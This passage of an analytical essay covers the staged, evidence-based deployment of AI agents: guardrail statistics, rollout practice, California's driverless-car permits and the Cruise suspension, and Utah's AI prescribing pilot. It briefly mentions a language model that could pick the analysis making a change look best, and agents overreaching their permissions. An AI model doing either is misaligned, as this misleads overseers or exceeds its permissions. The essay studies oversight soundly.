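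Suppose the clerks make 48 errors in their 2,400 replies, or 2%. The agent then passes with up to 55 errors. At 55, its observed error rate is 0.29 points above the clerks', and the upper 95% limit on the difference is 0.98 points. With 56 errors, the limit exceeds one point and the agent fails.

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of d. A margin of half a point needs about 9,700 emails per group. A margin of two points needs about 600, but it allows the agent almost twice as many errors as the clerks make. Because the smaller sample is tempting, the company should decide how much extra harm it can accept before anyone calculates the sample size.

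The calculation also assumes that the agent is no worse than the clerks. For the same 80% chance of a pass, the company needs about 10,900 emails per group if the agent's true error rate is 2.5%, and about 950 if it is 1.5%.

### Five guardrails at once

The email agent needs more than one guardrail. The company might also count rude replies, unanswered questions, complaints, and suppliers who have to write again.

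If an agent has to pass every guardrail, adding more of them doesn't make it easier for a bad agent to get through. An agent that is worse by the full margin on wrong dates passes that test 5% of the time, and having to pass four other tests can't raise that chance. So each guardrail can use the full 5% level without correction for multiple tests.

Success metrics do need a correction for multiple testing, because a single improvement is enough to satisfy the rule. If five independent success metrics are each tested at the 5% level and none has really improved, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, the same as for the five tests on separate samples in the previous section. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 5% among the success metrics, so each of the five is tested at the 1% level.

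Extra guardrails make it harder for a good agent to pass. If each guardrail is independent and has 80% power, an agent as good as the clerks on every guardrail passes all five 33% of the time (0.8^5) and all ten 11% of the time. The loss is smaller when guardrails measure nearly the same thing, because they tend to pass together. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, five almost perfectly correlated guardrails all passed 77% of the time.

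Their remedy is to divide the risk of rejecting a good change as well. With G guardrails and a total risk of 20%, each guardrail gets 20%/(G + 1), and the remaining share goes to the success metrics. With five guardrails, each needs about 97% power. This raises the second z value in the formula above from 0.842 to 1.834 and nearly doubles the required sample, from 2,400 to about 4,700 per group. In a simulation with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, Spotify's full rule approved a good change 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them.

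According to Schultzberg and colleagues, experimenters hesitate to name a metric as a guardrail if doing so would require too large a sample. If they then consult that metric anyway when they decide, the decision's error rate is unknown. For the email agent, two or three guardrails with enough data are probably better than ten without enough. The company can still run deterioration tests on the other metrics.

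### Letting gains pay for harm

Some companies instead combine their metrics into a weighted score, often called an overall evaluation criterion. Suppose a company values a minute of a clerk's time at 50 cents and estimates that a wrong date costs $100. An agent that saves four minutes per reply gains $2 per reply, which offsets two extra wrong dates in every 100 replies, so its error rate could rise from 2% to almost 4% and the score would still be positive. If it saved ten minutes per reply, its error rate could rise to almost 7%. Under a hard limit of one extra percentage point, both agents would fail at those error rates, however much time they saved.

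*AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose changes to a recommendation service, write the code and analyse the live tests. The system weighs several business objectives in one "exchange" score, so one guardrail moving the wrong way does not automatically stop a change. The paper argues that this avoids rejecting good changes because of noise, which is a problem when five separate guardrails stop two good changes out of three. A hard limit also doesn't account for the size of the gain. It would reject an agent that made slightly too many errors even if the agent cut suppliers' waiting time from a week to a minute. And anyone who sets a margin has already accepted some harm in return for some gain, without stating how much gain justifies that harm.

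However, Schultzberg and colleagues point out that designing a good score takes long research and broad agreement within the organisation, and that experimenters can find a complicated score hard to interpret. A more serious objection for agents is that the gains and harms often fall on different people. The company saves the clerk's time, while the supplier plans payments around a wrong date. The $100 in the score may cover the cost of an apology and a corrected email, but none of the supplier's losses.

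*AgentX* combines the two methods. Severe deterioration blocks a change outright, while moderate deterioration sends it to a human reviewer, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. This is safer than a pure score, but the reviewer decides on the exception after seeing the gain, when refusing is hardest. An agent's protocol could allow similar exceptions if it specified, before the trial began, how much gain would offset a given amount of harm and the maximum harm allowed. The email company could reasonably use a score for trade-offs between its own time and money, and keep hard limits for harm to suppliers.

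### From 1% of users to everyone

Companies usually start by giving a new feature to a small share of their users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an example from Uber in which a feature goes to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with one day at each step. Until the last step, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. A sequential test, like those in the previous section, checks for harm throughout. If it finds any, the developer or the system can switch the feature off for everyone.

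A harm can go undetected in a small group, so before the final step, Zhao and colleagues require enough data to detect a harm of a size set in advance.

The simplest of several ways to choose the steps is a fixed schedule. A risk-based method picks the largest group for which the estimated chance of exceeding a set loss stays below, for example, 10%. In a replay of real Uber data with an artificial change of about 5% in one metric, the risk-based method detected the change after 44 hours on average and exceeded the loss limit in 12% of runs. A slow fixed schedule also exceeded the limit in 12% of runs but took 58 hours. A faster one took 52 hours and exceeded it in 22%. Adjusting the group size to the results therefore saved time without exceeding the limit more often, at least for a harm of this size.

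*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) examines how teams at LinkedIn expanded experiments to more users, at a time when the company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. In 2015 the teams used over 300 different sequences of rollout percentages. They spent about six days on each step, whether it covered 5% of users or 50%. The paper recommends moving quickly through the small steps, which are meant to catch serious damage, and staying at 50% for at least a week, because an even split gives the most precise comparison.

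Smaller rollout steps can be riskier than larger ones. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Exposing 10% of users to it for two weeks loses more revenue than exposing 50% for two days, and only the 50% step provides enough data to detect the loss.

The paper's algorithm allows up to a 20% chance of moving to a larger step when the harm is above the limit, but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding back a safe change. The paper justifies this imbalance by citing LinkedIn's ability to identify bad experiments quickly. If the algorithm is still undecided after seven days, it recommends moving up. In a replay of 484 past experiments, it moved 71% of them to the 50% step in about half the time they had originally needed. These settings are reasonable for a change of font colour, but for an agent that sends payments, the two error rates should be reversed and an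 undecided result should leave the agent at its current stage.

### Trials with agents at work

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a customer service agent at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 workers supervised the agent while it answered standard questions, and they handled everything else themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

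Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, and customer ratings showed no significant change. Only 5.8% of chats were of a type the agent could take. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Ratings in the other chats rose by 0.091 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention. The substantial harm in the eligible chats did not show in the overall average, so a guardrail for an agent should cover the cases the agent is eligible to handle separately from the rest.

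The improvement in the other chats also shows why Alibaba was right to randomise workers instead of individual chats. If each worker had handled chats from both groups, the agent would have improved the control chats too, and the comparison would have understated its effect.

Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended, before it could have had the full result for one of the quality measures. That measure is whether a customer gets in touch again about the same issue within seven days, and those seven days had not yet passed for chats in the last week of the trial. Wang and colleagues later found no significant change in this measure.

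Bojinov (2026) registered a more recent trial, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, with the American Economic Association as trial 17902. A large company planned to randomly assign staff to four groups to compare agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and standard Microsoft Copilot. The main outcome is work quality, and speed is one of the secondary outcomes. The registry lists the trial's dates as 17 to 27 February 2026 and its status as "in development".

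The company expected about 2,000 of its roughly 7,000 employees to take part, and according to the entry, sample size depends mainly on how many opt in. The field for the smallest effect the trial could detect is blank. With 500 people per group, a standard test would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two groups. If only 1,000 people joined, the difference would have to be about 0.25 for the same power. The company therefore can't know in advance how small a harm the trial could rule out, although the uncertain turnout doesn't bias the comparison, because people join before they see any results. Volunteers may also be better with AI tools than their colleagues, so a good result among them would be weaker evidence about the other 5,000 employees.

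Researchers have also begun to vary the amount of human review in experiments. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent that needs approval for every message, one that needs it only when software detects potentially sensitive information, and one that never needs it. An organisation could use the same design to compare two stages of a trial side by side.

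*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) shows why such experiments need guardrail metrics. In an early sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules got slightly more of the required actions done than those in the human-in-the-loop group, but their setup blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions the agent should not have taken). An experimenter who looked only at completed tasks would have preferred the setup with worse protection. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap in protection could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

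Agents now also help run product experiments. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes recommendation strategies, which the researchers test on 10% of live traffic against a control group of equal size. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a language model chooses which analyses to run, while ordinary code calculates every number. This guards against invented figures, but the model could still pick the analysis that makes a change look best. People therefore need to set the decision rule before the model gets access to the data.

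### Rare harms and actions nobody can undo

Product experiments work best when harms are common and mild, and they stop when the company switches the feature off. But some of the worst harms from agents are rare and permanent.

Suppose the clerks disclose another supplier's data once in 10,000 replies, and the company wants to rule out that the agent does so twice as often. The formula requires about 124,000 replies per group, or roughly ten years of the office's mail. Even LinkedIn, with millions of visitors a day, can run short of data, because 60% of its experiments affect fewer than 10% of active users. For harms this rare, comparing groups is as impractical a gate as requiring a clean record, so the company again has to withhold the permission or rely on its demotion trigger.

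Uber can switch off a bad feature, but the accounts office can't recall an email or easily recover a payment. Starting with 1% of users only limits how many people the agent deals with. An agent that can pay any invoice could send a very large sum to the wrong account while serving a single supplier. An agent's first stage therefore needs limits on its permissions, such as a maximum payment, as well as on the number of users.

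Handing the work back to a person may not repair the damage either. At Alibaba, monitoring software passed some chats to the human supervisor when it detected customer frustration. Ratings for those chats were 0.93 points lower than for similar chats handled entirely by people, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to make contact again. When the person took over only because the agent couldn't handle a question, the chat was 19% longer but the rating was not significantly lower. These comparisons rely on matching similar chats, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised results. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing, because frustrated customers usually reached a person late in the chat. If they are right, a protocol should make the agent hand over at the first signs of trouble, long before there are enough bad ratings to fail a guardrail.

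## Permits for driverless cars in California

Fatal car crashes are rare and irreversible, so they are as hard to test for as a leak of suppliers' data. California has still gradually allowed self-driving cars on public roads. Its first testing rules took effect in September 2014 and a revised set in April 2018, according to the history notes in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.30*.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened a much larger revision to public comment in April 2025 and then changed the text twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It announced the adoption of the new rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, the lawyer Ariel Wolf calls the approach "crawl, walk, run" and contrasts it with that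 of at least 26 other states, whose rules FreightWaves describes as less prescriptive.

### Three permits and a second regulator

The first permit allows testing with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and can take over immediately. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the company to have tested the cars in controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads, and to carry $5 million in insurance. A safety driver has a harder job than the clerk who approves emails, because the car acts first and the driver may have only a second to correct it.

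The second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. To apply, a company must have driven at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver. It also needs a communication link to every car, and staff who answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds.

The third permit, for deployment, lets the company operate outside a testing programme. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires another 50,000 miles of testing first, without a driver if the deployed cars won't need one. Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more, which California previously excluded, need ten times as many miles at each step.

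| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Miles required first, cars | Miles required first, heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Driverless deployment | No | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

A truck company can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California. Low-speed vehicles, which can't exceed 25 miles per hour, need only 10,000 miles at each step.

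Members of the public may ride in test cars, but only for free. To run a taxi service, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC issues its own series of permits, with pilot programmes for free rides and deployment programmes for paid ones, each with or without a driver. A company can therefore have the DMV's approval to remove the driver and still lack the CPUC's approval to charge fares.

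### The approved operating area

Each permit applies only within an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the company has designed its system to work. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the testing rules, defines this domain by features such as geographic area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. A company might specify certain districts of San Francisco, on streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour, at any hour but not in heavy fog.

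The operating domain determines most of the conditions under which the evidence is collected. The company must drive its required miles throughout the domain, so it can't collect them all on one quiet road. To get a deployment permit, it must also certify that its cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the domain. An AI agent's operator can similarly withhold tools and account access, which is much safer than instructing the agent to stay within its limits.

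A company must apply to change its driverless permit if it wants to:

- change the level of automation
- use a different type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- drive in a new area
- change the days or hours of operation
- remove a restriction, such as one on fog
- add a new make or model of vehicle.

These changes require at least 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. For a change to a driverless testing permit, a safety driver must be in the vehicle for those miles. A company that wants to extend its driverless tests from daytime to night therefore goes back to using a safety driver for the new hours. Returning to an earlier stage for only the new work is a good rule for agents too. If the accounts office wants its email agent to handle contract disputes, the office can return to prior review for disputes alone.

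The California DMV asks for each test vehicle's software version when a company registers the vehicle, but a software update doesn't by itself trigger a new review of the permit. The 50,000 miles in the mileage rule don't all have to be driven on one version either. Under the deployment rules, companies must certify that they will make any updates needed to improve safety.

There is a reasonable argument for not requiring 25,000 more miles after every update, since that would delay fixes for dangerous faults. But an update can also introduce a fault, and the permit counts the old version's miles toward the new one. The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would be stricter. The stricter rule seems better for AI agents, because a company can replace the whole model overnight and can often rerun a test set in hours. The rule could exempt urgent fixes if it restored closer review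 until the new version had its own results.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). Setting this to 5% gives

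n = −ln(0.05) × 100,000,000 / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles.

This calculation applies the rule of three to miles instead of replies, and it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Less serious outcomes can be assessed over fewer miles because they happen more often. The last column of the table shows how many of each an average human driver would have in California's 50,000 miles.

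| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | Expected in 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 0.0005 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 0.04 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 0.1 |

California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is one 5,500th of the distance needed to show that a driverless car is no deadlier than the average human driver. A car 100 times as deadly would still have about a 95% chance of completing those miles without killing anyone. Even for ordinary crashes, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because an average human driver would cover the same distance without a crash about 91% of the time. The 500,000 miles required for trucks is still only one 550th of the distance needed to assess deaths, assuming the same death rate.

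The 50,000 miles can reveal frequent faults, such as freezing at roadworks or stopping in the middle of a junction. If a particular fault never occurs in that distance, its true rate is probably below one in 16,700 miles. When a safety driver is present, the crash record reflects the driver's performance as well as the car's, so a car that would have hit ten cyclists has a clean record if the driver braked each time.

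Under the old rules, companies had to report every takeover. The California DMV dropped those reports because, it said, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report only takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking.

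The old count was a poor basis for granting permits because a company could improve it by telling its drivers to intervene less, just as the accounts office could improve its agent's record by getting the clerk to approve more drafts. The new count depends on the company's own judgement of what was a failure, and the company has an incentive to report fewer failures because it wants the permit. An agent trial could avoid both problems by logging every intervention and having someone outside the team classify a random sample.

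The California DMV must approve a complete deployment application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The approval clause sets no maximum crash rate, so the decision depends heavily on the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The company submits a description of that evidence rather than all of it, and the DMV may consult outside experts.

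The DMV requires at least 50,000 miles of testing but sets no pass mark for the results. This is defensible for deaths, because no limit on them could be tested over that distance. But the DMV could have set a limit for frequent faults, such as cars getting stuck in traffic. Without one, a company can't know beforehand what results would fail, and an official who wants to approve its application has more freedom to do so.

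### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published one in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025, more than 1,100 times California's minimum mileage for a phase.

The study compares Waymo's crashes with human crashes in the same cities, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction came at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Junction crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

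The study doesn't test deaths as a separate outcome, because 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. It is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people. That makes it reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but this assumes that rare fatal crashes have much the same causes as common ones.

The comparison with human drivers is open to several objections. People don't report many minor crashes to the police, so the researchers adjust the human injury rate upwards, and part of the measured benefit depends on that adjustment. The average human driver includes drunk, exhausted and newly licensed ones. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with professional drivers, which would probably show a smaller benefit. The study is also Waymo's own and uses mileage that Waymo supplied, although the crash data come from reports that federal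 rules require it to file.

None of these seems likely to explain away a reduction of 85% or 96%. The context in which the miles were driven is a more important limit. The miles come from several software versions, so they are evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software as much as about any one version. They also come from city streets, and Waymo began taking the public onto freeways only in November 2025. California is right to require separate test miles for a new road type, because a car that is excellent at junctions could still be mediocre at merging at 65 miles per hour.

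### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

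Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the playback, and that the Cruise employees in the meeting never mentioned the dragging.

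On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first permit stage. The company soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained either suspended permit.

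In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of seeing one in 50,000 miles is therefore between 0.05% and 0.5%. Because a mileage requirement was very unlikely to reveal this fault, the DMV's response after the crash mattered far more, but it was delayed because Cruise had evidence that the DMV lacked.

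The 2026 rules retain immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information. They also require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter. That data would have been little help in the Cruise case, because the car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. The DMV can demand more data, but it has to know what to ask for. An AI agent's log should continue well past the first error and go directly to someone outside the team that built the agent.

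Besides suspending a permit or making a request, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or order a person back into the car. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice for a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The California DMV draft defines this as a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured before an investigation is complete. The operator of an agent that sends payments could adopt the same rule and stop the agent before finding out what went wrong.

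Getting a permit back is easier than getting it in the first place. The company describes how it has dealt with the problem, and the rules on reinstatement require no new test miles. This is a weakness because the repaired system is a new version. Even 25,000 miles with a safety driver wouldn't prove that the fault in Cruise's system was gone, but they might show whether the repair had introduced a new fault that occurs often. Recreating the crash many times in simulation and on a closed track would be a better test.

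### Taking the monitor out

Outside California, companies have removed their safety staff in other ways. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without an employee, mixing a few unmonitored cars into the monitored fleet and planning to increase their share. Running both kinds of car in the same city at the same time is a good design because it allows a direct comparison. But Tesla did not announce a mileage or crash rate that would determine how fast the share could grow. California would first have required Tesla to complete 50,000 miles with someone in the driver's seat.

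Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026 (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to have the rules repealed (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Both companies have to start with a driver in the cab, however far their trucks have driven in other states, because at least 100,000 of the 500,000 required miles must be in California. This is a sensible way to treat evidence from another context, because it gives the companies credit for most of their earlier miles but still makes them test on the roads they want to use.

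California has decided to fine robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A crash rate would not capture this harm, because a car can block a fire station without hitting anything.

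## AI prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah has let software renew prescriptions, and later write new ones, under agreements that resemble California's permits. A doctor checks every decision at first, and review becomes lighter as the company completes more cases. Like California's mileage rule, the first agreement specified how many cases the company needed but not what the results had to be.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, makes the agreements. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can work with the agency that regulates an industry to set a rule aside for one company for up to 12 months, and it can extend that period twice, but it can't rewrite the rule. For prescribing, the regulator is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

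### What the Doctronic agreement requires

The first clinical pilot went to Doctronic, a company whose software renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the version in force, despite its title. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026 (Deseret News, 2026).

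A patient proves who they are and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If a renewal looks appropriate, it authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the case looks complicated or the information conflicts, it refers the case to a doctor.

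Doctronic's software is allowed to renew prescriptions only for drugs on an agreed list, the formulary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the list at 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The software can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Part 3C of the company's proposal, which the agreement incorporates, sets out three phases:

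1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the renewal goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and clinical outcomes every year.

The phases are prior review, retrospective review and sampled review, in the same order as for the email agent. They are long enough to expose common faults, since finding no cases of a harm would put the upper limit on its rate at 1.2% after 250 independent cases and 0.3% after 1,000.

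Sampling is much less likely to catch rare errors. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one dangerous error in every 1,000, or 12 in a year. A 5% sample has a 46% chance of including at least one of the 12, and a 10% sample has a 72% chance. Unless patients or pharmacists complain, the company could easily go a year without noticing any of them.

The proposal lists "benchmarks" for each phase. In the first phase, Doctronic measures how many eligible requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it (the concordance rate) and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The third adds customer satisfaction and the time a renewal takes.

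The signed agreement sets no numerical threshold for any of these benchmarks, so promotion depends only on the number of cases. A concordance rate of 80% would meet the agreement's terms as well as one of 99%. For the first measure, it isn't clear whether a higher value is better, because software that approves more requests may be more useful or just less careful.

The agreement also has no rule for moving back a phase. Doctronic must report any patient harm it learns about, and the state can demand a plan for fixing problems or end the agreement at any time for any reason. Those are strong powers, but officials are left to decide what is bad enough to justify using them after they have seen the results. The office's FAQ describes a stricter practice for clinical pilots in general, in which a tool typically must reach a numeric agreement rate to advance, but Doctronic's signed agreement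 contains no such rate.

### Whether 250 means patients or prescriptions

Accounts of the first phase differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients across all drugs.

The state changed the rule after signing. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, and now each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve each move. So the signed text counts patients, the amended rule counts prescriptions, and only the amended rule applies per group. (The FAQ's description of the old rule is slightly off, since the signed text says patients.)

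The change is an improvement. Suppose 5% of requests are for blood thinners. The original 250 patients would have included about 12 who take them, and even if none of those 12 were harmed, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 22%. The software would still have begun renewing blood thinners without prior review because it had done well on antihistamines and vitamins. With 250 blood thinner cases and no harm, the upper limit falls to 1.2%.

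The signed formulary sorts drugs into at least nine classes. If those are also the groups in the amended rule, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. Rarely prescribed groups may never advance, which is acceptable because they stay under prior review.

The groups are still broad. The formulary's cardiovascular class has more than 35 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about seven per drug, and most would probably be for a few popular ones. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also makes the total slightly less informative, because a patient who renews the same pill three times now adds three to it.

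Counting prescriptions "filled" also leaves out the ones physicians blocked. A group with 250 filled prescriptions and 60 blocked would reach the count, and so would a group with 250 filled and two blocked. The office would have to notice the difference when it decides whether to approve the move, and the published rule sets no threshold for blocked prescriptions.

### What the agreement rate measures

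Utah published an early progress report on its page for the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* about three months after the service began. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published medical risk scale to grade the cases in which its software and its physicians disagreed, and it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged harm to ordinary users unlikely.

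Physicians were still approving every renewal, so they deserve part of the credit for the clean record, as California's safety drivers do for theirs. The graded disagreements are better evidence of how the software itself performs.

The progress report gives no agreement rate, but a hypothetical example shows how to interpret one. Suppose the software recommends renewal for 70% of requests, physicians agree with 90% of those recommendations, and reviewers judge 70% of escalations appropriate. Each percentage has a different denominator. Out of 100 requests, the software recommends 70 renewals, and physicians disagree with seven of them. In the second phase, those seven renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them.

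The 90% agreement rate becomes more precise as the number of cases grows. With 250 requests, the software recommends 175 renewals and physicians disagree with 17 or 18 of them, so the true agreement rate could be roughly 85% to 94%. With 1,000 requests, the range would be about 88% to 92%.

The 70% figure for escalations covers only cases that the software passes to a doctor. Three in ten of those cases don't need a doctor, so escalating them wastes some of the doctor's time and delays the patient. The figure doesn't measure how often the software fails to escalate a case that it should, which is the error that could hurt someone.

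The AI's agreement with physicians is a useful early measure because it is available on the first day, but it is a poor substitute for measuring harm.

The rate at which software and doctors disagree doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. A doctor might overrule the software because they prefer a 30-day supply to a 90-day one, or because the drug is causing internal bleeding. Software that disagrees with doctors over minor matters in 9% of cases is safer than software that disagrees in 1% of cases and is dangerously wrong each time. Doctronic's risk grading addresses this, but the company does the grading itself.

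A program can also achieve a high agreement rate by approving everything. If physicians would renew 95% of the requests they see, a program that approved every request without asking any questions would agree with them 95% of the time. Doctronic designed its software to escalate doubtful cases, but an agreement rate still means little unless it is compared with the rate that approving everything would achieve on the same requests.

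The signed agreement refers to Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians", and a reviewer on the company's payroll has some reason not to delay its product. A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, or stop checking. If the reviewer works from the same patient answers and dispensing records as the software, both can make the same mistake. For example, neither would notice that a patient's kidneys had started to fail if the patient had no symptoms.

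Harm also takes time to appear. A patient who receives 90 days of an unsuitable drug may not get ill until week ten, long after the reviewer has recorded agreement with the AI. To measure harm, the state would need to follow patients after their renewals run out and compare their hospital visits and side effects with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. It should also count the harm that delays can cause, such as when a patient waits weeks for a routine blood-pressure refill.

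Doctronic's own study shows how much the agreement rate depends on what is compared. The company reports in its proposal that its software and clinicians chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of 500 urgent-care consultations, and that their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Diagnoses therefore differed for about 95 patients, but treatments differed for only four. This may be reasonable, since many minor infections call for the same rest and fluids, but it means that "aligned" is a loose standard. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, which covered urgent care rather than renewals of drugs that patients have taken for years.

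### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the Division of Professional Licensing, recommended in a letter that the pilot be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They objected that they had heard about the pilot only after patients could already use it. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, without which patients can stay on an outdated or unsuitable drug "for months or years".

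The parties signed the agreement more than ten weeks before it was announced on 6 January, the date the letter gives for the agreement, so there had been time to consult the state medical board. In its proposal, Doctronic even presented the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn, and promised to share benchmark results with it.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that a licensed physician still approved every renewal. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalations, and to comment on future proposals. They added that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase.

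Prior review by doctors in the first phase is a convincing reason not to suspend the pilot in April. If the doctor really checks a renewal before approving it, the patient is in much the same position as before the pilot. But the board was mainly worried about software acting alone in the second phase, which review in the first phase doesn't address. "Consistent safety" could mean almost anything, so the board might have achieved more by asking for a pass mark instead of a suspension.

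In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after an organisation has accepted it and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did. A pass mark alone wouldn't solve this problem. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

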